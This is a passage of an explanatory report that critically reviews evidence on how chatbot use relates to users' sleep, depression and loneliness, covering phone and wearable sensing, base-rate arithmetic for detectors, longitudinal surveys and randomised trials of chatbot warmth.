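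| Method | Patients | Healthy people | Patients' sleep compared with healthy people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist device | 8 h 22 min | 7 h 55 min | 27 min longer |
| Mattress sensor | 8 h 5 min | 7 h 35 min | 30 min longer |
| Morning question | 7 h 26 min | 7 h 14 min | 12 min longer |
| Phone | 7 h 7 min | 7 h 10 min | 3 min shorter |

The patients slept about as long as everyone else according to the phone data, but nearly half an hour longer according to the wrist data. Most of the difference comes from the patients' wake times, which averaged 7:32 by phone and 8:58 by wrist device. Perhaps they checked their phones and went back to sleep, or lay awake in bed while the wrist device counted it as sleep. Nobody can tell which without a laboratory recording, but the error in at least one of the devices depends on whether the user is depressed.

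### What staying at home can mean

Even a perfect record of where Joan goes would not show why she goes there. Someone with depression, a *StudentLife* participant with a deadline and someone with a new baby may all move less. What a pattern of movement means also depends on a person's job, income and culture, as *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* notes. More movement is not always a good sign. In one study included in the systematic review *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions* (2026), patients who visited more places had more symptoms of mania.

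Movement is only loosely related to depression, as its many causes would suggest. Terhorst, Knauer and colleagues (2024), in *The Relation Between Passively Collected GPS Mobility Metrics and Depressive Symptoms*, pooled 19 studies with 2,930 participants. The share of time people spent at home had a correlation of just 0.10 with depressive symptoms, so it accounts for about 1% of the differences between people. Distance travelled had the strongest correlation, at −0.25, which accounts for about 6%. The pooled correlation for normalised entropy was −0.17, compared with the −0.58 that Saeb and colleagues had found in 18 people.

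Even these correlations may be too high. Terhorst and colleagues calculated that 79% of the studies were too small to reliably detect a correlation of 0.20, and they found signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished.

Like the *StudentLife* correlations, the pooled figures compare people with one another. Only three of the studies examined whether a person is more depressed in weeks when she stays home more, and their results varied too much to pool.

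### Small studies and few outside tests

*Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of passive sensing published between 2015 and early 2025. The median number of participants was 60.5, and only one study (2%) included external validation, which means testing a model on people from a different study or setting than the one that produced it. Nineteen studies collected data for a week or less, which is too short to observe a decline like Joan's.

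Shen and colleagues reviewed only studies in which at least 70% of participants had a mental disorder, and they excluded conference papers and studies of passing moods or stress. Their figures therefore describe attempts to detect diagnosed illness, whereas most of a developer's users are not ill.

External validation matters because a model can learn patterns that hold only for the people it was trained on. In a sample of 60 students from one campus, the depressed students might happen to live in the same distant dormitory, and a model could then predict depression from the length of the walk to class. Testing it on other students from the same sample would not reveal the mistake.

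### Moving to new groups of people

Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, applied the same procedure to 57 students on one campus and 5,262 people across the United States, all of whom used the same mood-tracking app. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen depressed person higher than a randomly chosen person who is not depressed. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.82 for the students and 0.57 for the national sample, where a model using only demographic characteristics did slightly better, at 0.59.

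Müller and colleagues trained separate models for the students and the wider population, so the drop did not come from applying the students' model to strangers. Location data predicted depression less well in the wider population. The researchers also divided that population into groups of similar people, such as young adults in cities, and trained a new model for each, but the average AUC was 0.52. Grouping people by how they moved around did not help, nor did keeping only those with the most location data. Some of the students' original AUC of 0.82 may also have been luck, since there were only 57 of them.

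Adler, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning for passive mental health symptom prediction*, noted that nobody had assessed whether such models hold up across studies, and made a first attempt by combining data from *StudentLife* with data from people with schizophrenia. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLOBEM Dataset*, released several years of phone and wearable data so that researchers could test models on data from new users and new years. The team tested 18 algorithms for detecting depression, including some designed to find patterns that hold across groups. The algorithms showed potential, but none generalised adequately.

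Progress since then has been modest. Shen and colleagues searched for studies more than two years later and still found only one with external validation. Some researchers now at least test their models on people whose data were not used in training. *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* (2026) trained models on 195 people with depression and tested them on another 50. The models predicted answers better than chance for 12 of 15 questions about mood, interest and pleasure. This is evidence that sensors pick up something about how people feel, but predictions can beat chance and still often be wrong. The 50 people also came from the same study as the other 195, so this was not external validation.

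### Depressed people with ordinary data

Depression also looks different from person to person. Lampe, Collins and Lee (2026), in *Interindividual differences in digital phenotypes of major depressive disorder*, collected 90 days of phone and wearable data from 297 people with depression. They chose five markers that earlier research had linked to the condition: disturbed sleep, low activity, low heart-rate variability, more screen time and social withdrawal. They then used a statistical method to group people with similar combinations of values.

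The method found two or three groups. The smaller groups slept less, lay awake more, had lower heart-rate variability and had less contact with others. But one large group had moderate, fairly stable values on all five markers. If an AI system caused depression like this group's, the markers might barely change.

Sleep, heart-rate variability and social contact best distinguished the groups. Screen time, which chatting itself increases, was less useful for telling them apart. The study had no comparison group without depression, so it cannot show how much even the more distinctive groups differed from healthy people.

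### What phone data add to a questionnaire

A developer could also ask people how they are, so phone data need to add information that the answers don't give. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety*, tested this in 95 South Korean adults, only one of whom had a psychiatric diagnosis. Clinicians rated each person's depression at the start and two weeks later, while an app recorded movement, light, screen use and which apps people opened. A model then predicted whether each person's score had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

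With the phone data, age, sex and the first clinical score, the model had an AUC of 0.74. Without the clinical score, the AUC fell to 0.57 and the model's predictions were correct 47% of the time. Always guessing "no change" would have been correct just as often, because 47% of the participants did not change.

The first score is so informative partly because someone who starts at zero can only stay there or get worse, while someone who starts unusually high will probably drift back down. Most participants had scores near zero. A model can use these patterns without learning anything about a person's life. The researchers did not report a model that used the first score without phone data, so the phone data may have contributed modestly or not at all.

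They also sorted participants by patterns of phone use. The 14 people whose depression scores improved most were heavy phone users, mainly during the day. The group is tiny, but the result is a reason to be careful about treating total screen time as a warning sign, since an hour with a chatbot at lunch could mean something quite different from an hour at 2 am.

### Missing data, different phones and unequal errors

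Kim, Park and colleagues had to exclude 63 of their 158 participants. Of those excluded, 52 had not given permission to track their apps, partly because an early version of the study app did not check for it. Such exclusions would be a serious loss in a study of chatbot use, because people who don't want to reveal which apps they use may include those who spend their nights talking to a chatbot.

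Gaps in the data are also informative. One study in *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions* found that the completeness of patients' movement data and the timing of their survey responses were related to their later symptoms of schizophrenia. People who are doing badly may delete an app or forget to charge a watch, and as with unanswered mood questions, these gaps can make a group seem to be doing better than it is.

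Researchers' rules for handling gaps in the data can make this problem worse. *Understanding sleep and smartphone use in diverse adolescents through passive digital monitoring* (2026) counts a week as valid if it has at least one usable night. If Joan's phone dies on six bad nights and records one good one, her week would look good under a rule like this.

The measurements also depend on the type of phone. *Cross-Platform Availability of Smartphone Sensors for Depression Indication Systems* (2025) found that Android phones and iPhones have consistently had motion sensors, GPS, cameras and battery readings, while others, such as barometers and step counters, spread gradually and more so on Android. A model that relies on a sensor some phones lack will do worse on those phones. In the study by Lopaczynski and colleagues, sleep estimates from iPhones had smaller errors than those from Android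 phones, though only five participants used Android. Kim, Park and colleagues accepted only recent Samsung phones. If rich and poor users tend to own different phones, a difference between phones can be mistaken for a difference between social groups.

Some groups' sleep is harder to measure on any phone. Lopaczynski and colleagues looked for sleep only between 9 pm and 11 am, and the app that Kirshenbaum and colleagues used stopped recording at 10:39 am, so neither method could properly measure the sleep of a nurse who works nights. Lopaczynski and colleagues tried widening their window by four hours, but the errors grew because the method began to mistake time away from the phone for sleep.

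There is little evidence on whether predictions are less accurate for some groups. In the national sample, Müller and colleagues found no consistent disadvantage by ethnicity, education or sexual orientation, but predictions for rural groups were repeatedly among the least accurate. Similar accuracy across groups is little reassurance when the model is close to guessing for everyone. Kim, Park and colleagues correctly predicted changes in anxiety for 67% of men and 53% of women, and for 70% of people over 27 and 50% of younger people. These gaps could be due to chance, but with about 50 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

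### Why most flagged users would be false alarms

The hypothetical detector described earlier, whose alarms were correct less than one time in fifty, was better than those in the suicide-risk studies. A more realistic detector might have 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, meaning that it flags 80% of the people in a serious state and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Even that is far better than the GPS model's performance on the national sample.

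If one user in 1,000 is in a serious state, then among a million users it makes 800 correct flags and 99,900 false ones. The share that are correct is

800 / (800 + 99,900) = 0.8%

or about one in 126, and the detector still misses 200 people who are in a serious state.

The detector's flags are unreliable mainly because the condition is rare. In a clinic where one patient in five is in a serious state, two-thirds of its flags would be correct. Among a million ordinary users, it would need a specificity of about 99.92% for even half of its flags to be correct. Repeated checks produce more false alarms. If the detector checked everyone weekly and its errors were independent from week to week, 65% of users with nothing wrong would receive at least one false alarm within ten weeks.

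### When errors cancel in an average

A developer can compare two versions of an assistant without knowing which individual users were flagged correctly. Suppose 10% of users sleep badly with the old version and 12% with the new one, and a detector of poor sleep has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity for both. It would flag 17.0% of users of the old version and 18.4% of users of the new one. Many of the flags would be wrong, and the measured gap would be 1.4 percentage points instead of 2, but the developer would still correctly conclude that the new version is worse for sleep. False alarms are about equally common with both versions, so they mostly cancel out when the two rates are subtracted.

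Changes in rare outcomes are hard to detect even when comparing averages across groups of users. If the new version doubled the share of users in a serious state from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the share flagged would rise only from 10.07% to 10.14%. That difference would be hard to tell from chance even with a million users on each version.

The comparison also assumes that the detector makes the same mistakes with both versions. For any measurement,

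difference in measured averages = true difference + difference in average errors

If phones underestimate everyone's sleep by half an hour, the error cancels out when two versions of an AI system are compared. But the new version might also change how often the detector is wrong, perhaps because its users have their screens on later. If the detector wrongly flags 10.1% of unaffected users instead of 10%, the share of all users flagged rises by about 0.1 percentage points. A doubling of serious cases would raise it by less.

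Night-time chatting could make the longest-stretch method that Mahir and colleagues used overstate lost sleep, because the method ignores only interruptions of up to five minutes. Suppose Joan sleeps from midnight to 7:00 except for a ten-minute chat at 3:20. Her longest stretch is now from 3:30 to 7:00, so the method records a loss of three and a half hours when she lost only ten minutes. If one version of the assistant led more people to chat in the middle of the night, it would appear to cause a large loss of sleep even if they all went straight back to bed.

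Smaller distortions are probably more common. If a user spends the last 20 minutes before falling asleep chatting on her phone instead of reading a paperback, she sleeps as long as before, but her phone records 20 minutes less sleep. Late chats on a laptop cause the opposite error, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### How defenders respond

Researchers who favour passive sensing accept many of these problems but think they can reduce them. *Passive sensing at scale to advance the understanding of mental health* (2025) argues that phones and wearables could reveal changes in activity, sleep and movement just before someone becomes unwell, and could replace questionnaires about physical activity with continuous measurement. This seems right for activity, because few people can remember how much they moved on a particular day last week.

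Personal baselines remove errors that stay constant. If Joan's phone always misses half an hour of her sleep, it will still measure a change correctly. Lopaczynski and colleagues suggest building individual baselines into future models for this reason. But a baseline cannot remove an error that starts at the same time as the change. If Joan starts chatting in bed in October, the phone's error may change too, and comparing October with September will not reveal how much of the apparent loss of sleep is real.

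Larger samples make averages more precise and let researchers check accuracy separately for different kinds of people. They can also show that an impressive early result held mostly for a small group, as happened with the link between GPS data and depression. Such findings weaken the case for some of the measures, but not the case for collecting the data.

The best response is to combine passive data with questions. The results from Kim, Park and colleagues are discouraging for phones used alone, but they also show how useful one earlier rating is. Answers can be biased too, since people misremember their nights and may not want to admit how late they were up, but these biases mostly have different causes from a phone's. A 3:20 am chat that halves Joan's recorded sleep would probably reduce her own estimate the next morning only slightly. In the Finnish study, the morning answers agreed with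 the wrist device somewhat better than the phones did (correlations of 0.45 and 0.30), and they required one question a day.

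## Surveys that follow AI users over time

Most of the evidence on how heavy AI users are doing comes from questionnaires rather than phone or watch data. In one of the largest surveys, Yusen Zhai and colleagues analysed answers from nearly 100,000 young US adults. Those who asked AI systems about their health had 52% higher odds of screening positive for anxiety and 46% higher odds for depression, according to the University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026). Screening positive means scoring above a cut-off on a questionnaire, which is far more common than having a diagnosis.

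The published 52% is an increase in odds, which are the share of people who screen positive divided by the share who don't. About 52% of the people who asked AI about their health screened positive for anxiety, compared with 43% of those who did not ask, so they were only about a fifth more likely to screen positive. Their odds were 52/48, which is 44% higher than the other group's 43/57. The published increase is slightly larger than 44%, probably because the researchers adjusted for age, ethnicity, sex and socioeconomic status.

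MyChesCo's *Daily AI Chatbot Use Linked to Higher Rates of Depression, Study Finds* describes a similar result from a survey of 20,847 US adults in April and May 2025. People who used chatbots daily for personal reasons were more likely than non-users to have at least moderate symptoms of depression, and they reported more anxiety and irritability.

Neither survey shows whether AI use or symptoms came first, because each measured both at the same time. Someone who finds a lump may ask a chatbot about it because she is already anxious. The answer may also raise new worries that lead to more questions, a cycle that Zhai thinks could reinforce anxiety. Or the lump may cause both the anxiety and the questions. The university's list of adjustments does not include physical health.

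What people use AI for also matters. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 review, describes a study of young adults in which using AI for emotional support was associated with more depression and anxiety, while using it for learning was associated with less. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a survey of 1,131 users of the chatbot platform Character.AI, found that intensive use was associated with higher well-being, but use for companionship with lower well-being. The obvious explanation is that people look for comfort when they feel bad. Repeating such surveys doesn't do much to establish what causes what. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, found a positive correlation between depression and compulsive use in all four studies that compared them, but the direction of causation was still unclear.

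### How repeated surveys look for a direction

If loneliness drives chatbot use, people who are lonely in one survey should use chatbots more by the next. If chatbot use drives loneliness, heavy users should become lonelier. Researchers often test both possibilities with a cross-lagged model. For the effect of chatbot use on loneliness, it is

L₂ = a + sL₁ + bC₁ + e

The equation L₂ = a + sL₁ + bC₁ + e predicts a person's loneliness in the second survey (L₂) from her loneliness (L₁) and chatbot use (C₁) in the first. The constant a sets the overall level, s measures how much loneliness persists, and e covers everything else that affects L₂. The coefficient of interest, b, estimates how much lonelier heavier chatbot users were by the second survey than lighter users who were equally lonely in the first. Swapping L and C gives the equation for the opposite direction, in which loneliness predicts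 later chatbot use.

The model can find an effect where there is none. Suppose Maya's loneliness is usually 6 out of 10 and she talks to a chatbot five evenings a week, while Tom's is usually 3 and he does so once a week. Maya takes the first survey in a good month and Tom takes it in a bad one, so both score 5. By the second survey they are back to 6 and 3. Because they started with equal scores and the heavier user ended up lonelier, b is positive, even though both only returned to their usual levels and the chatbot affected neither of them.

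To avoid this mistake, researchers can subtract each person's average from their scores and test whether they become lonelier than usual after chatting more than usual. Maya and Tom never changed how much they chatted, so they would no longer count as evidence that chatbots cause loneliness. This method requires several surveys, since two are not enough to tell someone's usual level from a good or bad month.

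Comparing people with their own averages removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as a shy temperament, but not of things that change, such as Joan's breakup. Changes in depression could also distort the comparison. *Reciprocal effects between loneliness and sleep disturbances from adolescence to mid-adulthood* used surveys from 1995, 2006 and 2017 to test whether loneliness leads to poor sleep or the reverse. Most of the links in either direction disappeared once the researchers adjusted for anxiety and depression.

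The time between surveys matters too. If Joan loses an hour of sleep one night because of a long chat and catches up by the weekend, surveys four months apart will miss it.

### Loneliness measured in two ways

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) reports the most informative survey so far. It covered 2,149 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia, who responded up to four times over 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 979 people completed all four rounds and another 466 completed three. In each round, participants reported how often they had used chatbots socially over the past four months, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% had done so in any given round.

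Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt and with a broader measure of social connection. On the single question, people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use went on to feel more isolated. On the broader measure, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

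Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves. A moderate amount of chatting with a chatbot could leave someone feeling more isolated without changing their general sense of having people in their life. This is plausible, and if it is right, the broader measure of social connection would be poor at detecting harm within a few months.

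The single question may also have produced a false positive, because one answer on one day is a rough measure of loneliness. If two people give the same answer but one is really lonelier, she may also chat more, and her existing loneliness will then appear in the statistical model as an effect of the chatbot. A broader measure usually has less of this error. The two results may not conflict, since "not significant" means only that the data could not rule out an effect of zero. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

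The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier, because only the first finding appeared with both measures. A developer's choice of question could determine whether a system seems harmful, so the developer should make that choice before seeing any results. Sensor data might give yet another answer. In *StudentLife*, the amount of conversation around students was not linked to their loneliness.

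Folk and Dunn also asked about life events, including breakups. People who had been through a breakup tended to feel less connected four months later, but they did not use chatbots more. This is some evidence, though not strong, that breakups like Joan's are a less serious confounder than they seem. Few people in any sample break up in a given four months, and someone who talked to a chatbot every night for three weeks after a breakup might be back to normal by the next survey.

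### A year with Character.AI

People who use AI for companionship might be affected more. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots that play roles such as fictional characters, romantic partners and mentors. About a year later, 439 of them, including 108 who had stopped using the platform, answered a second survey.

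The researchers measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they treated them as companions, and how willing they were to confide in them. They measured well-being by averaging answers to six questions on life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support. The table shows the main links they found. Each number is how many standard deviations one measure differs by when the other is one standard deviation higher.

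| Link | Intensity | Companionship | Confiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use at the start → use a year later | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Use at the start → well-being a year later, directly | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Use at the start → well-being a year later, through continued use | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Use a year later → time with people in person, same survey | −0.17 | −0.14 | −0.15 |
| Time with people in person → well-being, same survey | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

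None of the direct links in the second row can be distinguished from zero. After accounting for people's initial well-being and later use, the researchers found no clear link between how much people used Character.AI at the start and their well-being a year later.

The indirect links in the third row are statistically significant but tiny. People who used the chatbots more at the start tended to use them more a year later, and heavier use at that point went with slightly lower well-being. For intensity, multiplying the two steps (0.42 and −0.08) gives −0.03, about a third the size of the change in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI for two weeks. The companionship result also depends on how the researchers measured it. The table uses people's own descriptions of their relationships with the chatbots. When Zhang and colleagues instead used people's ratings of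 their purposes for using the chatbots, the indirect link was −0.01 and no longer significant.

They argue that AI companions lower well-being by displacing time with other people. The last two rows fit this, since heavier users spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people felt worse. But all three measures in those rows come from the second survey, so we don't know which came first. Someone whose friends have moved away might start spending her evenings on Character.AI, and someone who feels low might both avoid people and chat more. The first survey did not measure time with people, so we can't tell whether the heavy users had cut back on seeing friends or had never seen much of them.

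As a check, the researchers simulated what people's use might have been between the two surveys by mixing their first and last answers in different proportions. The link with lower well-being remained in every version, which they take as a sign that it is robust. But it was weaker the closer the simulated use was to the first survey. So well-being was mostly related to how much people were using chatbots at the time, as one would expect if feeling bad leads people to chat.

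The intensity score also reflects more than time spent chatting. Its seven questions include whether people feel out of touch when they haven't talked to the chatbots for a while, and whether they would be sorry to lose them. A lonely person could score high on these questions without chatting for long.

### Who answers the second survey

Only 37% of the original Character.AI users returned for the follow-up survey. Most of the others had left Prolific, the site where Zhang and colleagues recruited them, and could not be contacted. According to the researchers, about nine in ten of those still on the site answered, which is reassuring because few people seem to have refused.

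The people who returned had lower well-being at the start and had used the chatbots less intensively than those who did not, so the heaviest users were under-represented. The researchers corrected for this with a Heckman model, which uses each person's answers to the first survey to estimate their chance of returning and includes that estimate in the later analysis. The model cannot fully correct for reasons for dropping out that the first survey did not measure, such as a crisis in the months between surveys.

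Dropout can also make a group seem to decline. Average agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second. This drop doesn't show that a year of Character.AI made people less happy, because the first average includes all 1,182 people and the second only the 439 who returned, who were less happy to begin with.

Even a real decline in users' social contact would have to be compared with changes among other people, because people were already talking less before chatbots became popular. The Association for Psychological Science describes an analysis by Valeria Pfeifer of recordings from more than 2,000 people in 22 studies. Between 2005 and 2019, the number of words people spoke per day fell by about 338 each year, or 28% in total.

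### Students, workers and people seeking advice

Most people use AI for practical tasks, so surveys of companion users miss most of the effects AI could have. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months and distinguished seven uses, including conversation, advice, translation and programming. At a single point in time, using ChatGPT to ask questions or seek advice was linked to greater loneliness and, through loneliness, to lower well-being. The researchers found no such link over the six months.

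The study found a link between loneliness and asking ChatGPT for advice in a single survey, but the link disappeared when the researchers looked at changes over time. They suggest that the effects may be short-lived. It is at least as likely that lonely people ask ChatGPT for advice because they have fewer people to ask, which would also explain both results.

Only programming was associated with declining well-being over time, and loneliness did not explain the association. Perhaps people with demanding deadlines wrote more code with ChatGPT and also felt worse. The association could also be due to chance, since the study tested seven uses. If it is real, a developer that monitored only companionship would miss it.

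Studies of students also disagree on the direction of the effect. The 2026 review of adolescents found little research that followed them over time, but it describes a Chinese study in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, while dependence did not predict worsening mental health. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times and found effects in opposite directions. Students who felt more supported by chatbots were less lonely at the next survey, by about 0.9 points on a 8-to-32 loneliness scale for each SD of support. But they also became slightly more anxious about social interaction, and students with more of this anxiety later became lonelier. The increase in loneliness through anxiety was small, at 0.04 SD.

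A chatbot might comfort a student now while making conversation with classmates seem harder by comparison. Alternatively, students who were becoming socially anxious might have begun to value the chatbot more, which the order of the surveys would not rule out.

### How well people report their own AI use

All of these surveys rely on people's own reports of how much they use AI. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, tested such reports for older technologies, mainly phones and social media. They combined 66 comparisons of reported use with use logged by devices or accounts, covering about 52,000 people. The correlation was 0.38, so self-reports accounted for only about 14% of the variation in logged use. Of 49 self-reported averages, only three were within 5% of the logged average, and the rest were evenly split between too high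 and too low.

A later study of TikTok users, *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), found somewhat better agreement between reported and logged use. About 60% of users reported a range of daily use that matched their logged time to within 25%, and nearly all the others overestimated their use.

People may also misjudge what they use AI for. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) collected 140,000 prompts from the chat histories of 52 volunteers. They classified those that asked an AI for a judgement or decision about the volunteer's own life, such as whether to leave a partner. The volunteers underestimated how often they did this, and many were surprised and unhappy when they saw the analysis of their chats. This is a problem for any survey that relies on people to sort their use by purpose, as the Japanese one does.

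Random error in reported use makes correlations look weaker than they are. If the true correlation between chatting and loneliness were 0.20 and people reported their chatting as inaccurately as in the review by Parry and colleagues, a survey would find a correlation of only about 0.08. Some of the tiny effects in these studies could therefore be underestimates.

Errors in self-reported use may not be random. Someone who feels bad about her evenings may remember spending more of them with a chatbot than she did, which would create a link between low mood and reported use even if mood and actual use were unrelated. Scales of "problematic" use are particularly prone to this bias because they measure how people feel about their habits. Parry and colleagues found that such scales had a correlation of just 0.25 with logged use, so a link between depression and problematic AI use may be weak evidence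 about the effects of time spent with AI.

As with sensor data, comparing Joan's reports with her earlier ones removes an error that stays constant, but not one that starts in November because she has begun to worry about her AI use.

Logs avoid these problems, but the people who share them may again not be representative. Only 237 of the 1,131 people in *The Rise of AI Companions* donated their chats. Developers already hold the logs, and OpenAI combined surveys of its users with their usage records in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

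### Chatbots and sleep

Devices measure sleep better than any other outward signal, but research linking sleep to chatbot use is scarce and mostly poor. In the largest recent survey, *Problematic generative AI use and mental health risks among Chinese university students*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method to sort 1,872 students at six universities into groups with similar answers. They labelled one group, with 19.8% of the students, "sleep-disrupted overusers".

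The label is stronger than the survey can support. The researchers defined the groups using six measures, including sleep problems, compulsive AI use and academic anxiety. Some students evidently have both poor sleep and trouble controlling their AI use, but the researchers surveyed them only once, so the results cannot show that either problem caused the other. The sleep scale also asked about bedtimes delayed by digital devices or AI, so staying up with a chatbot itself counted toward a worse sleep score.

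*AI Use Before Bed & Sleep Quality (2026 Survey)* (2026), published by the mattress company Amerisleep, reports that people who regularly use chatbots in the hour before bed take 34 minutes to fall asleep, compared with 22 minutes for people who avoid screens. The survey covered 1,003 Americans, but only 127 of them were regular bedtime chatbot users, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Could AI before bed be messing with your sleep* (2026). Because the comparison group avoided screens, the difference cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the phone. A third of the bedtime users said they were deliberately chatting instead of scrolling through social media, so the useful comparison for them is with an evening of scrolling.

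Any analysis of AI use and sleep that did not account for age would mix the effects of AI with those of getting older. Deccan Chronicle's *Heavy AI, Screen Use Linked to Poor Sleep, Survey Finds* reports averages from a national survey in India. Adults aged 25 to 44 used AI the most, but those aged 55 to 64 slept the least, at 5.64 hours a night. Men and women had nearly identical AI use and sleep quality.

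None of these surveys followed people over time or recorded their sleep with a device. A more useful study would collect chat logs, wearable data and answers to a morning question for several weeks, and test whether people sleep less than usual after chatting later than usual. Zhang and colleagues recommend continuous logging and experience sampling for future work on AI companions. These methods seem even better suited to studying sleep, because the effect of a late chat should appear the same night.

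Asking users each morning how well they slept would be worthwhile even if a wearable could measure their sleep perfectly. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), a study of the mental health chatbot Ash, measures sleep with a single rating from 0 to 10. It cites research in which people's ratings of how well they had slept predicted their well-being better than how long they had actually slept.

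*Assessing the Feasibility, Usability, Acceptability, and Efficacy of an AI Chatbot* describes a chatbot sleep coach that 42 adults used for an average of 58 minutes in total over two weeks. Afterwards they slept 1.4 hours longer a night and fell asleep about 31 minutes sooner. These improvements are very large for about an hour of use. People tend to join sleep studies when they are sleeping unusually badly, so many of the participants would probably have improved without the chatbot.

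## Experiments that assign or remove AI use

If a randomly chosen half of the sleep coach's volunteers had waited before using it, researchers could have measured how much people's sleep improves without it. Several teams have now run randomised trials with chatbots, but they studied loneliness, social contact and mood rather than sleep.

### What random assignment settles

Random assignment rules out confounding and reverse causation, but only for the factor researchers assign. If they assign each participant a chatbot with a particular voice but let participants choose how long to talk to it, they can attribute differences between the groups to the voice, but they can't attribute differences between heavy and light users to the time spent talking.

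Random assignment also makes the groups comparable only at the start, because some people will then drop out or ignore their instructions. Researchers usually handle ignored instructions by comparing everyone by the group they were originally assigned to, which is called intention-to-treat analysis. If a fifth of the people told to avoid AI use it anyway, avoiding AI will seem to have a smaller effect than it does, but the groups stay comparable. Dropouts are harder to handle because nobody knows what they would have answered.

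Participants also know what the researchers have asked them to do. A drug trial can hide who gets the drug by using a placebo, but a trial that asks people to give up ChatGPT can't hide this from them. This matters most when outcomes are self-reported, as they are in all the trials below.

### Trials that change how the chatbot behaves

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for four weeks using text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also assigned each person to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. Some OpenAI researchers worked on the trial, and OpenAI published a companion study of ChatGPT usage logs.

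None of the assigned conditions made a significant difference. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

The researchers did not assign how long each participant chatted, so the results don't show that heavy use caused the harm. Suppose a participant loses her job in the second week. The job loss gives her more time to chat and more to chat about, and it also makes her lonelier by the end of the month. Adjusting for how lonely she was at the start would not correct for this, because she lost the job afterwards. To find out what longer use does, the researchers would have had to assign some people to chat for longer.

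The lack of a difference between conditions doesn't show that ChatGPT had no effect on loneliness. Everyone in the trial used it, so the result would have been the same if all nine combinations had made people equally lonely. With only about 327 people using each mode, the trial could also easily have missed a difference of 0.1 SD between text and voice.

The March 2025 version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* reported differences between conditions after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. The revised abstract no longer reports any. Adjusting for time can undo the randomisation, because the condition itself may affect how long people chat. Suppose an engaging voice leads people who would otherwise chat for five minutes to chat for fifteen. Among those who chat for fifteen minutes, the voice group then contains many ordinary users, while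 the text group contains mostly people with some other reason to chat that long, such as loneliness. Comparing them would make the voice appear to reduce loneliness even if it had no effect on loneliness.

Kirk and colleagues came closer to the comparison a developer needs, because they tested five versions of one openly available model, Llama-3.1-70B, adjusted to range from cold to relationship-seeking. Their four-week trial had 2,028 participants. In another trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or UK policy.

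In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder versions on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people came to find the colder versions more engaging. Attachment did not fade in the same way. People who talked to the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future.

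Attachment and enjoyment both peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level.

None of this measurably affected people's lives outside the chat. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and well-being into a score for emotional health, and questionnaires on loneliness and social ties into a score for social health. Users of the relationship-seeking and colder versions differed by 0.00 SD in emotional health (95% range −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 SD in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These ranges are narrow, so if ten minutes a day with a warmer chatbot does affect the average person's emotional or social health within a month, the effect is very small.

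However, the fixed schedule may be the reason, since a chatbot that people use for only ten minutes a day can displace little sleep or time with friends, even if they find it appealing.

Participants also differed in ways the averages don't show. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of them as wanting the AI more over time while liking it less, which they regard as a possible sign of dependency. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, about one more person showed this pattern. It was about one more for every 11 people who had emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking version, compared with people who discussed policy with a colder one.

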